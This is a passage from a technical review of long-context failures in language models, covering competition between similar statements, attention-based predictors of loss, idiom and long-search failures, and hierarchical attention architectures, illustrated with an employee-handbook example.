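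- Length: the input contains too many tokens, whatever they say.
- Competition: other text resembles the evidence closely enough to draw attention away from it.

In real documents all three tend to grow together, so an experiment has to vary one of them while holding the others constant.

### Position and the U-shaped curve

The best-known evidence concerns where the relevant text appears. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models a question and a series of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it was near the beginning or end and much worse when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U-shaped curve, as Dangal and Shakya recount in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). This fits Yi and colleagues' finding that a question's tokens attend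 most to the first and last documents.

Attention also declines with distance, but the rate of decline does not reliably predict how well a model retrieves facts. Dangal and Shakya averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers of three small models. A token 50 places back received 79% to 90% less weight than a token five places back, and beyond that distance the decline levelled off. The models whose attention fell fastest were not consistently the worst at retrieving facts. Averaging over all heads obscures the few that do the retrieving. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) switched off 87 of these heads, and accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to zero.

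Later work moved the focus from position to length. *Context Rot* (Hong et al., 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 leading models and found that performance fell well before the input reached its maximum length. Its versions of the needle test varied how closely the question resembled the hidden sentence and whether similar but wrong sentences were present. "Context rot" has since become a common name for any decline in performance as the input grows. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) points out that the tests never lengthened the input with visible neutral text. This makes it hard to tell whether the models failed because of the number of tokens or because some tokens competed with the evidence.

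### What extra tokens do to the weight on the evidence

The softmax allows both length and competition to do harm, because the attention weights must sum to one and every extra token takes a share. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10 and the ordinary tokens have scores of 0. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 and $e^{0}$ is 1, the evidence outweighs a thousand ordinary tokens easily but not 32,000 of them. The table also shows what happens if three competitors match its score:

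| Ordinary tokens | Weight on the evidence, no competitors | Weight with three competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 32,000 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Three competitors in the short input lower the weight of the evidence more than 31,000 extra ordinary tokens do. Raising the score of the evidence by 3.5, the natural logarithm of 32, would restore its weight to 0.96 among 32,000 ordinary tokens. This does not help if the competitors' scores rise with it, because with $k$ competitors that have the same score as the evidence, its weight cannot exceed $1/(k+1)$, however short the input.

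In a softmax, the effect of length depends on the gap between the evidence's score and the scores of ordinary tokens. With a gap of 15, the evidence keeps a weight of 0.99 among 32,000 ordinary tokens. With a gap of 8, its weight falls from 0.75 among 1,000 tokens to 0.09 among 32,000. A passage that answers a question without sharing its words may well get a lower score, which would explain why accuracy on NoLiMa falls so fast with length.

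Ordinary tokens' scores vary, so the more of them there are, the higher the best-scoring one is likely to be. Ghaffari and colleagues, whose work Liu describes, modelled this effect and concluded that the evidence's lead over ordinary tokens has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$ for an input of $N$ tokens. By their estimate, the lead must be a little over a fifth larger at 32,000 tokens than at 1,000.

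### Neutral filler against competing statements

Liu measured the two effects separately in five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained one piece of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth, and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu built four versions of every input:

- Short: the evidence and the question, with nothing else.
- Neutral: filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
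- Competing: filler made of statements in the same form, about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51.
- Masked: filler that the model cannot attend to, with the evidence still at its original distance from the question.

The loss is the number of nats by which the correct code became less likely than in the short version.

Neutral filler did almost no harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its accuracy between 0.96 and 1.00 at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, with a median loss of at most 0.006 nats. The evidence in these inputs was often many thousands of tokens from the question, so distance alone did not stop the model from finding it. Three of the other models behaved similarly up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, which lost 0.57 nats at only 2,048 tokens.

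Competing statements of the same total length cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21. At 32,000 tokens the median loss was 4.76 nats, meaning the right code was about 117 times less likely.

Most of this damage came from one type of competitor. Because Liu drew the nouns at random, some of the competing statements were also about the river and gave it a different code. Others shared only the form of the evidence, such as a statement about the code of a lake. The table gives the mean loss, in nats, for inputs of up to 2,048 tokens:

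| Model | No other statement about the river | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.344 | 3.239 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.058 | 2.796 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.020 | 2.238 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.175 | 1.812 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.022 | 1.381 |

Liu also inserted up to five statements that shared only the form, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. The effect of hundreds of such statements is unknown, because every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a contradiction.

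These contradictions make the result harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests. If one statement gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives 7310, even a perfect reader would have to guess which is right. Inputs of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average, so accuracy at that length is low partly because the text doesn't always settle the answer.

Ambiguity explains only part of the loss. A reader who knew the code in the short version and split probability evenly between the conflicting codes would lose 0.69 nats with one contradiction and 1.10 with two. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 and 2.24. The model often put too much probability on a wrong code.

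### Attention as a predictor of failure

Liu then tested whether the loss follows the attention weight on the evidence. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short inputs, then measured their attention weight from the question's last token to the evidence in the longer inputs. The weight fell from 0.51–0.77 in the short inputs to 0.17–0.31 with competing filler.

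Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the input's length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The model could therefore lose about half its usual attention to the evidence with little increase in loss.

The comparison is somewhat biased against length, since the inputs in this analysis ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and a quantity that varies little cannot explain much. Liu found a similar gap at lengths between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens in the two models tested, but this is also only a fourfold range. In inputs without contradictions, where losses were small, the weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

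Liu did not change the attention weights to see whether the loss changed too, so the results do not establish that lost attention causes the failures. Dangal and Shakya did change attention, though for a different purpose. They raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, on the theory that these tokens pass context along. The tokens received 16% to 24% more attention at short distances, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and the largest model showed signs of harm. Extra attention therefore does not always help. The experiment did not test the effect of adding attention to the evidence.

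### The dispute over masked text

Liu's conclusion about length conflicts with that of Du and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length by itself harms performance. They hid all the filler from attention but left the position numbers as if it were still there. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, even though the hidden text could not compete for attention.

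When Liu repeated the experiment on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the accuracy of two models fell by 11 to 18 percentage points with 30,000 hidden tokens. The effect is real, but Liu disputes what it shows. On the river task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the filler visible did not lower it. When the filler is hidden, a model with RoPE still scores the evidence as if it were 32,000 tokens away, but has nothing in between to attend to. Liu argues that such gaps never occur in training, so masking tests how a model handles unfamiliar input.

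Liu's argument is strong for the river task, where the visible filler provides a direct comparison. It is weaker for reasoning. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU with 4,096 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5 |
| Masked text | 53.9 |
| Visible blank space | 36.0 |

Here too, masking did more harm than visible text, but blank space did far more harm than either, even though it contains no statement that could compete with the question. Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so, as Liu acknowledges, Du and colleagues could still be right about length in tasks that require reasoning. The evidence that length is harmless beyond 4,096 tokens comes from one synthetic task and one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

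### The two Pay passages as competitors

The handbook's parental-leave passage competes with the sick-leave passage for the employee's question, because the two differ only in their numbers. Liu's results suggest that the damage depends on how the model represents the headings. If earlier layers have mixed "Parental" and "Sick" into the vectors of their respective passages, the passages resemble statements about a lake and a river, which barely interfered with each other. Otherwise, they resemble two statements that give the same river different codes, and the model has to guess between six weeks and twelve.

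Because passages compete for attention, a model's use of distant text depends on how well it tracks nested topics. If it loses track of the headings, passages about related topics can appear to contradict each other. Suppose a handbook has four Pay sections, including ones for sick leave, study leave and jury service. If the question is about sick pay and the model scores all four alike, the right section gets at most a quarter of the attention. Deleting the chapter on expenses would hardly change this, since it contains few close competitors, but repeating "Sick leave" beside the right passage might increase its share a great deal.

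This is an extrapolation, because every statement in Liu's inputs named its own subject. The models never had to find the subject in a heading several lines or pages away.

### How many tokens a head needs

Text that doesn't resemble the evidence can still draw attention away from it. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) estimated how many tokens attention must keep for a model to predict about as well as it normally does. For every head, layer and query, they kept only the $N$ tokens with the largest attention weights and set the other weights to zero. The effective attention set size is the smallest $N$ that keeps the increase in loss within a chosen tolerance.

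Relatively small sets of the tokens with the largest attention weights were usually enough, though the size needed varied a lot among the nine models tested, which had 1 to 24 billion parameters. Random sets of the same size did much worse, so the largest weights tend to fall on tokens that matter for the prediction.

When Mudarisov and colleagues lengthened the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens while scoring the same last 128 tokens, the required number of tokens grew but its share of the input fell. The models' predictions also improved, so some of the added text must have been useful. To separate usefulness from competition, the researchers used a question-answering task from the BABILong benchmark in which the answer depends on one supporting fact. They kept that fact the same and increased the background text from nothing to 4,000 tokens.

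The fact's tokens moved down the attention ranking and received less weight, and in several models the required set size grew considerably. The loss on the correct answer rose in all four models they tested on this task. At the same time, any single background token became less likely to outrank a token of the supporting fact. The fact still lost ground because there were so many more background tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues express this in a simple model. If $K$ of the $L$ tokens are useful, and each other token has a chance $p_L$ of outscoring the weakest useful one, the expected number of tokens needed to include all the useful ones is

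$$\mathbb{E}[N] = K + (L-K)\,p_L$$

For example, suppose five tokens are useful, and the chance falls from 2% to 1% as the input grows from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. The expected number rises from about 25 to about 45, while its share of the input falls from 2.5% to 1.1%. The experiments on longer inputs show the same pattern.

Part of the growth may have nothing to do with finding information. When the kept weights sum to 0.6 instead of one, the head's output shrinks even if the dropped tokens carried nothing new. Let $M$ be the sum of the kept weights, and let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ be the weighted averages of the kept and dropped value vectors. Deleting the dropped tokens produces the error

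$$e_{\text{del}} = (1-M)\,\mu_T$$

If the remaining weights are divided by $M$ so that they sum to one again, the error becomes

$$e_{\text{ren}} = (1-M)\,(\mu_T-\mu_S)$$

If all the tokens had the same value vector, keeping only tokens with a total attention weight of $M=0.6$ would cause an error of 40% of the output without rescaling and no error with it. In the experiments, rescaling could substantially reduce the number of tokens required and how fast that number grew with background text. A larger effective attention set therefore does not always mean that a model needs more facts.

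The results qualify Liu's claim that added length does little harm, since background text with no special resemblance to the evidence still raised the loss. The filler may explain the difference, because natural text contains more accidental matches for a question than random numbers or one repeated sentence. Qwen was again relatively robust, and its required set size increased only weakly and unevenly.

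### Current models at up to a million tokens

All of these experiments used small or medium-sized models, and the best current models handle much longer inputs. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current general model, accepts a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

OpenAI tests its models on a benchmark called MRCR. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and has to reproduce the reply to one particular instance, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains. A question might ask, for example, for the third of eight poems on the same subject. MRCR is therefore a test of competition as well as length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores, in percent, for the version with eight near-identical requests:

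| Model | 256K to 512K tokens | 512K to 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, almost solves the task. It rarely chose the wrong reply, even with seven close competitors in an input of more than half a million tokens. Length can still matter, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 18 points between the two ranges although the number of identical requests stayed at eight. But the rest of the conversation also grew and may have contained weaker competitors.

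The score does not show that GPT-6 Astra tracks nested topics. To find the third of eight poems, a model has to count matching requests in order. An employee's question about sick pay instead requires the model to find the right "Pay" section by the heading above it.

The GraphWalks benchmark comes closer to testing whether a model can follow a structure. It fills the input with the links of an artificial network, and the model must either name the nodes that link directly to a given node (its parents) or carry out a breadth-first search, which spreads outward from a node one step at a time. Agentpedia reports the F1 scores that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5, a predecessor of the current Mythos 5.2. With a million tokens of input, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on finding parents and 79.4 on the search, compared with 91.1 on the search with 256K tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.3 on finding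 parents and 68.1 on the search with a million tokens.

At the same length, then, a task with many dependent steps was much harder than one with a single kind of lookup. Placing a passage in an outline resembles the easier task because it means finding the heading above the passage, and tracing the passage up through several levels repeats that lookup. But a reader of a handbook must infer which heading each paragraph belongs under, whereas the links in GraphWalks are all explicit.

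### Evidence that a model finds but does not use

A model can locate the right passage and still fail to use it in its answer. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) tests this with idioms. One input begins by describing a warehouse that stores sacks of kidney beans and lentils. Up to 128K tokens of neutral administrative text follow, and the input ends with "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans." The model has to decide whether Riley revealed a secret or spilled actual beans. In a paired version, the opening describes a team guarding confidential plans, which makes the figurative reading correct.

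For each case, He and colleagues gave the model three separate prompts. The first asked for the meaning of the idiom. The second asked only which scene the text had described, to check whether the model could find the distant evidence. The third removed the scene, to find the model's default reading. This let them measure how often the distant scene corrected the default when it was wrong.

Eight models identified the scene in 98.9% to 100% of these cases but used it to correct their default reading in 80.6% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gap, 98.9% against 80.6% over 175 cases. The scene almost never misled the models when the default was already right, so their failures were concentrated where the distant text conflicted with a familiar reading. The models made 19 errors on "cold feet", and in all 19 the model had correctly identified the literal scene in the other prompt.

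With separate prompts, a model might have found the scene in one and missed it in the other, so He and colleagues asked three of the models both questions in a single prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified all 50 scenes in every condition but still misread four or five of the idioms. MiniMax-M3 had a smaller gap between the two tasks, and GLM-5.1 had none.

The gap between finding the scene and interpreting the idiom does not appear to come mainly from distance. DeepSeek V4 Pro never scored at least 90% on both tasks beyond 512 tokens, but it still interpreted 88% of the idioms correctly at 128K tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash found every scene at 512K and a million tokens, and interpreted 86% of the idioms correctly at 512K and 88% at a million. Adding 16 misleading cues to the filler changed DeepSeek V4 Flash's default reading far more than its ability to find the scene, which again suggests competition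 between meanings.

The models' settings may also explain part of the gap. Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 interpreted every English idiom correctly, and they were the three models that ran with their providers' default settings. He and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the other five and list its effect as a question for future work. Writing out its reasoning might help a model take the warehouse into account before it chooses an answer. He and colleagues also deliberately chose expressions with strong default meanings, and their 25 English idiom families are a small sample.

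A trial with 20 items gave weak support for an effect of position. With 8K tokens of text, when Qwen3.6-35B found the scene, it used the scene correctly 95% of the time if it came at the start or near the end, and 85% of the time if it came in the middle. This fits the U-shaped curve, but a ten-point difference is only about two items. At 32K tokens, the model did no better with a late scene than with one in the middle.

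The same kind of failure could occur with a handbook. Suppose a heading says that a chapter applies only to staff hired before 2020, and a newer employee asks about a rule several pages below it. A model might name the heading correctly when asked, but still give the employee the old rule because nothing near the rule mentions a date. Making the heading easier to find would not help this model, because it would still need to apply the heading while reading the rule.

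### Long searches that end too soon

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies four large open models that search and read documents step by step, adding each search result and piece of reasoning to their input. The questions come from three benchmarks, including BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find information on the web.

Accuracy dropped sharply as searches grew longer. Wrong answers were mostly confident early on, but later the models more often gave up or gave an answer they had called uncertain in their reasoning, long before they filled the context window. With the standard method, which keeps everything in the input, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches on BrowseComp ended with the model giving up or giving an uncertain answer, and 33.8% ended with the right answer.

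Hard questions lead to longer searches, so the link between length and failure could reflect difficulty. To check this, Xia and colleagues ran every question five times and grouped the questions by how often the model succeeded. Even on questions that a model usually answered correctly, its failures often involved giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer. The researchers also labelled a search step as a struggle if the model was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Among GLM-4.7's searches of similar length, those with more struggling steps generally ended in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer more often. Among searches with a similar share of struggling steps, longer ones generally ended in these ways more often. The content of a search and its length therefore both seem to matter.

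Telling the models to continue made almost no difference, reducing GLM-4.7's rate on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the input worked better. When GLM-4.7 replaced its accumulated text with a summary each time it reached 32K tokens, the rate dropped to 1.4% and accuracy rose to 49.0%. But the model also made 62.8 tool calls per question instead of 27.7, and 41.6% of its searches ended without an answer because they reached a limit. Some of the gain therefore came from searching for longer. Xia and colleagues describe such methods as a way of using more computation on a question.

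These failures also differ from those in the idiom and river tests, because a model that gives up may not have found the evidence yet. Newer systems search much better. OpenAI reports a BrowseComp score of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, though its setup differed from that of Xia and colleagues, who used a sample of 100 questions. A weaker model that opens a long handbook one section at a time might read the Pay sections for study leave and jury service, find nothing about illness, and stop before it reaches sick leave.

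## Attention built on fixed segments or document sections

In Liu's tests, statements that resembled the evidence hurt performance far more than neutral text of the same length. One way to reduce this interference is to prevent most pairs of tokens from attending to each other. Several designs fix a hierarchy before the model reads the text, so that tokens attend mainly within their own sentence or segment and summaries carry information between these units. Some take the levels from a document's headings, which usually follow its topics. Others cut the text into equal pieces or group it by distance, so their levels reflect only position. Newer designs, such as the one in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026), instead train the model to select chunks.

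A fixed hierarchy also saves computation, so a gain in speed or accuracy need not come from topic structure. HiCI appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The other designs date from 2016 to 2024, and their results are of historical interest because they come from models much smaller than today's.

### Words, sentences and segments

The idea is older than the transformer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, labelled documents such as reviews with their star ratings. A recurrent network first turns each word of a sentence into a vector $h_{it}$ that carries some context. Attention then combines the words of sentence $i$ into one vector:

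$$\alpha_{it} = \frac{e^{u_{it}\cdot u_w}}{\sum_{t'} e^{u_{it'}\cdot u_w}}, \qquad s_i = \sum_t \alpha_{it}\, h_{it}$$

Here $u_{it}$ is a transformed copy of $h_{it}$, and $u_w$ is a single learned vector that stands for "what is the informative word". The model compares each word with this vector, not with the other words, so computation grows in proportion to the length. The same two steps then combine the sentence vectors into a document vector.

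On Yelp reviews from 2013, the network reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for a convolutional network that treated the review as one sequence. A version that kept both levels but replaced attention with plain averages reached 67.0%, so most of the gain came from the levels. The comparison is loose, because the figures for the one-level networks came from earlier papers. The average review had only nine sentences, so the levels separated sentences and not topics.

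*An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification* (Chalkidis, Dai and colleagues, 2022) follows the same plan. Its Hierarchical Attention Transformer (HAT) packs whole sentences into segments of up to 128 tokens and puts a summary token at the start of each. In three layers out of four, tokens attend only within their segment. In every fourth layer, only the summary tokens attend to one another. An input of 4,096 tokens has 32 segments, so attention within segments compares 32 × 128² = 524,288 pairs of tokens, instead of about 16.8 million with full attention.

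The main baseline was Longformer, in which each token attends to a window of neighbours and a few global tokens attend to everything. With the same window of 128 tokens, HAT scored 0.2 to 2 points higher on four of five tasks. On the fifth, labelling paragraphs of human-rights judgments, HAT scored 82.6 and Longformer 66.7, but a Longformer with a window four times as wide reached 80.4. HAT trained 40% to 45% faster and used 10% to 20% less memory. Its advantage was therefore mostly efficiency, which can also raise accuracy by letting a model read more of a document. Dai, Chalkidis and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, found a clear benefit from processing longer text.

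HAT's segments end at sentence boundaries but can cross section boundaries. In the handbook, one segment could contain the end of the parental-leave passage and the heading "Sick leave", and its summary token would mix the two branches.

### Anchor tokens for sentences and sections

The Hierarchical Document Transformer (HDT), which He and colleagues published in 2024, uses the document's own sections and sentences as its units. It inserts an anchor token at the start of the document, of each section and of each sentence. Every token gets three position numbers: its section, its sentence within the section and its place within the sentence. An anchor has zeros at the levels below its own. For example, the fourth token of the second sentence of section 3 is (3, 2, 4), that sentence's anchor is (3, 2, 0), and the section's anchor is (3, 0, 0). HDT encodes these numbers with sines and cosines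 in the embeddings, whereas Xiang's paragraph coordinates rotate the queries and keys.

Two tokens may attend to each other if at least one of three conditions holds:

- They are in the same sentence, counting its anchor.
- Both are anchors in the same section, either of the section itself or of its sentences.
- Each is the anchor of a section or of the whole document.

The model sets all other scores to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. The number of pairs it compares is proportional to $n \times s$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is the length of the longest sentence. For a handbook with 50,000 tokens in 100 sections, each with 20 sentences of 25 tokens, HDT compares about 1.4 million pairs per head, while full attention in an encoder compares 2.5 billion.

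Information can still travel between any two tokens, but it takes several layers. Suppose each kind of leave is a section and its heading counts as a sentence. "Sick" reaches the word "pay" in the sick leave passage in three steps, through the heading's anchor and then the anchor of the sentence about pay. "Parental" needs five steps to reach the same word because it must also pass through both sections' anchors, so the correct branch has the shorter path. Words in the two Pay passages never attend to each other directly, so the passages compete only through their anchors.

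This works only if the levels match the handbook's tree. With three levels, someone might instead make "Sick leave", "Parental leave" and the Pay subsection under each into four separate sections. Their anchors would all attend to one another, and the model would have to infer from their order which Pay section belongs to which kind of leave. He et al. say the design can handle deeper hierarchies, but they describe only a three-level version in detail.

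They first tested HDT on ListOps, a set of nested list operations such as finding the largest of several numbers, one of which may be the result of another operation. BERT reached 75.9% accuracy and HDT 79.7%. When they restricted attention further, so that each operation looked only at its own operands, accuracy rose to 86.2%. The structure clearly helps here, but the tree in ListOps is exact and the answer depends on following it.

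For real documents, they used a benchmark that ranks scientific papers by how closely they relate to a given paper. The scores are mean average precision, where 100 is a perfect ranking:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 61.5 | 67.6 |
| HAT | 64.6 | 69.4 |
| HDT | 66.3 | 70.6 |
| HDT, trained without arXiv papers | 64.8 | 70.2 |

The comparison with HAT comes closest to testing real sections against arbitrary segments. HDT leads by 1.6 points before fine-tuning and 1.1 after, but it had trained on 1.9 million scientific papers from arXiv. Without those papers, its lead shrinks to 0.2 points before fine-tuning and 0.7 after, and the two models still differ in training data and input length. The evidence that HDT learns faster is stronger. When He and colleagues trained a Longformer from scratch in the same setting, its loss fell more slowly than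 HDT's.

SCROLLS, a collection of long-text tasks, comes without section marks. With each text cut into pseudo-sections of 32 sentences, HDT still beat LED, the encoder-decoder version of Longformer, by more than two points with fewer parameters. The gain evidently did not require real sections. Neither model came close to the billion-parameter models of the time, one of which scored 43.5 to HDT's 31.4.

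On 4,096 tokens, HDT took 80 milliseconds, about the same as HAT, which uses fixed segments and took 78. Longformer took 179.

Other designs use the document's structure. *StructFormer* (2024) bases its attention mask on titles and headings during pretraining. *H²MT* (2026) leaves attention unchanged and uses the document's hierarchy to look up stored memories of the text.

### A bias for each relation in the heading tree

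Cao and Wang (2022), in *HIBRIDS*, did not forbid any comparisons. They changed the scores instead, adding a learned number that depends on how two tokens' sections are related in the tree of headings:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(q_i \cdot k_j + B[\text{path}(i,j),\ \text{level}(i,j)]\big)$$

The path is the number of steps between the two sections in the tree, with a minus sign if the key's section comes earlier in the document. The level is the depth of the query's section minus the depth of the key's. Each head has its own table $B$, with one entry for each combination of path and level.

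For a query in the sick-leave Pay section, the table treats every other section on the leave branch differently:

| Section of the key | Path | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | −1 | 1 |
| Leave | −2 | 2 |
| Parental leave | −3 | 1 |
| Pay, under parental leave | −4 | 0 |

The earlier toy calculation gave "Parental" and "Sick" equal weights of 0.37 because the head had no information about position. If training sets the bias to 1 for a parent section, −1 for the parent's earlier sibling and 0 for everything else, the weight on "Sick" rises to 0.71 and that on "Parental" falls to 0.10. Unlike the correction from RoPE, this one does not change if someone adds three paragraphs on medical certificates between the heading and the passage. Of these designs, only this one represents the handbook's nesting directly in the score.

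Because the bias saves no computation, any gain must come from the added information. Cao and Wang tested it by giving a model sections of a US government report and a broad question. The model had to write a summary that answered the question, followed by a nested set of narrower questions and answers. The baselines included plain Longformer, Longformer with a special token marking each section's level, and biases that depended only on distance in tokens or in sections. The table gives the F1 score for the nesting of the output and the average number of corrections that three human judges made to each hierarchy:

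| Model | Nesting F1 | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 12.67 | not tested |
| Section tokens with levels | 12.74 | 4.62 |
| Separate section encoder | 11.77 | 4.17 |
| Bias by token distance | 12.43 | 3.77 |
| Bias by section distance | 12.54 | not tested |
| HIBRIDS | 13.26 | 3.67 |

HIBRIDS did best on both measures, but the margins are small and all the F1 scores are low. By the judges' count, hierarchies generated with the tree needed only 0.1 fewer corrections each than those generated with plain token distance. Removing the level from the table lowered F1 by 0.51 points, which is most of the gain over Longformer, while removing the path length lowered it by 0.18. This suggests that depth mattered more than the exact relation. The separate section encoder added two million parameters and had the worst nesting score, so adding more components for hierarchy did not guarantee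 a better result.

The learned biases also differ from those in the toy example. In the encoder, they increased attention to a section's grandparent and preceding sibling and reduced attention to its children. For a token under "Sick leave", the preceding sibling is "Parental leave", which is the wrong place to look for an answer about sick pay. That pattern may suit summarisation, which has to relate neighbouring sections. It shows that a model with access to the tree learns to use it in whatever way helps with the training task.

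HIBRIDS also needs a correct tree of headings, and its bias affects only pairs of tokens that the model compares. Cao and Wang used Longformer with a window of 1,024 tokens, so a heading several pages above a passage would usually be outside the window.

### Exact comparison nearby, averages far away

*H-Transformer-1D* (Zhu and Soricut, 2021) sets the levels by distance. The idea comes from numerical analysis, where engineers compute the forces between nearby objects exactly and treat distant objects in groups. The paper also draws on a 2018 study of recurrent language models, which found that word order mattered only within about the last 20 tokens, while more distant text seemed to contribute only a rough sense of its content.

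The method builds a binary tree over positions. Each parent's query and key are the averages of its two children's, and its value is their sum:

$$\tilde{k}^{(l+1)}_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tilde{k}^{(l)}_{2j} + \tilde{k}^{(l)}_{2j+1}\big), \qquad \tilde{v}^{(l+1)}_j = \tilde{v}^{(l)}_{2j} + \tilde{v}^{(l)}_{2j+1}$$

The values in a block can be summed because every token in the block receives the same unnormalised weight. At the lowest level, each token attends exactly to the tokens in its own small block and the blocks on either side. At the next level, pairs of tokens attend to somewhat more distant pairs, then groups of four to groups of four, and so on. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the input's length. With blocks of 16 tokens, an input of $L$ tokens needs about $5 \times 16 \times L$ comparisons, or four million for a 50,000-token handbook.

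Averaging can hide a single important word. Suppose a distant block of four tokens contains "Sick", which scores 4 with the query, and three words that score 0. Exact attention gives "Sick" an unnormalised weight of $e^4 = 54.6$ and the others 1 each. After averaging, the block's score is 1, so every token gets $e^1 = 2.7$. "Sick" loses 95% of its weight, and the loss grows with the size of the block. The error matters most when the answer depends on one distant heading.

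H-Transformer-1D averaged 61.4% accuracy on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks on long sequences of text, symbols and pixels. The standard transformer averaged 54.4%, and BigBird, the best earlier method, averaged 55.0%. On the One-Billion Word benchmark, H-Transformer-1D had a perplexity of 20.25, compared with 24.8 for a standard transformer of the same size. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss in nats, so H-Transformer-1D's loss was about 0.2 nats per word lower.

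Saved computation does not explain these results, because a method that only approximated full attention should not beat it. Zhu and Soricut take them as evidence that the hierarchy matches the structure of language. A simpler explanation is that the design favours nearby text, which usually helps to predict the next word. The One-Billion Word results support this reading, because that dataset consists of separate sentences in shuffled order and so contains no sections or long-range topics. The advantage also disappeared on a task of judging whether a dashed path connects two points in an image, where the standard transformer scored 71.4% and H-Transformer-1D 68.8%.

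The levels are unrelated to topics. Adding one word to the handbook's first line would shift the text in every later block by one token, so "Sick" might share a block with "leave" in one edition and with the last words on parental pay in the next.

### Summaries of equal segments

HiCI, from Zeng and colleagues, also cuts the text by position but adds summaries that the model learns to write. It takes its plan from a psychological theory of reading, in which people first form local ideas and then integrate them. Each attention layer works in three steps:

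1. Local construction. The layer divides the input into equal segments. Eight learned queries attend to the tokens of each segment $X_i$ and produce eight summary vectors, $L_i$.
2. Global integration. The layer takes the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and normalised mean of all the summary vectors. Four more learned queries turn these statistics into four global vectors, $G$.
3. Broadcast. Each segment's tokens attend to the global vectors, their own segment's summary and one another.

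In the last step, the queries come only from the segment's tokens, while the keys and values also include the summaries. The weight that token $t$ in segment $i$ puts on item $j$ is

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{m \in C_i} e^{s_{tm}}}, \qquad C_i = G \cup L_i \cup X_i$$

where $s_{tj}$ is the usual attention score and $C_i$ holds the four global vectors, the segment's eight summary vectors and its tokens.

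For $T$ tokens in segments of length $S$, the number of comparisons is proportional to $T \times S$. This grows linearly with input length only if $S$ stays fixed. Most of the experiments used four segments regardless of length, which cuts the comparisons to a quarter of the number in full attention but leaves the growth quadratic.

Zeng and colleagues added HiCI to the pretrained models LLaMA-2 and Qwen3-8B and trained them briefly on longer inputs. Their main baseline was LongLoRA, which also attends within segments but shifts the boundaries in some heads, so that information can cross them. The ablation below, on the 7B LLaMA-2, gives perplexity on a collection of old books. The models that received further training did so at 8,000 tokens. ChunkLLaMA extends the context without any training:

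| Version | 4K tokens | 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full HiCI | 7.01 | 6.93 |
| Without local summaries | 7.13 | 6.99 |
| Without global vectors | 7.25 | 7.04 |
| Segments only | 8.01 | 7.54 |
| LongLoRA | 7.35 | 7.14 |
| ChunkLLaMA | 7.15 | 6.98 |

The summaries clearly help compared with segments alone, and the global vectors matter more than the local ones. But HiCI's lead over LongLoRA at 8,000 tokens is only 0.03 nats per token, and ChunkLLaMA is even closer. HiCI has a larger gain on Qwen3-8B, where it reduces perplexity by 14% at 48,000 tokens, but the baseline is the original model without extra training, so the gain combines the effects of the hierarchy and the added training.

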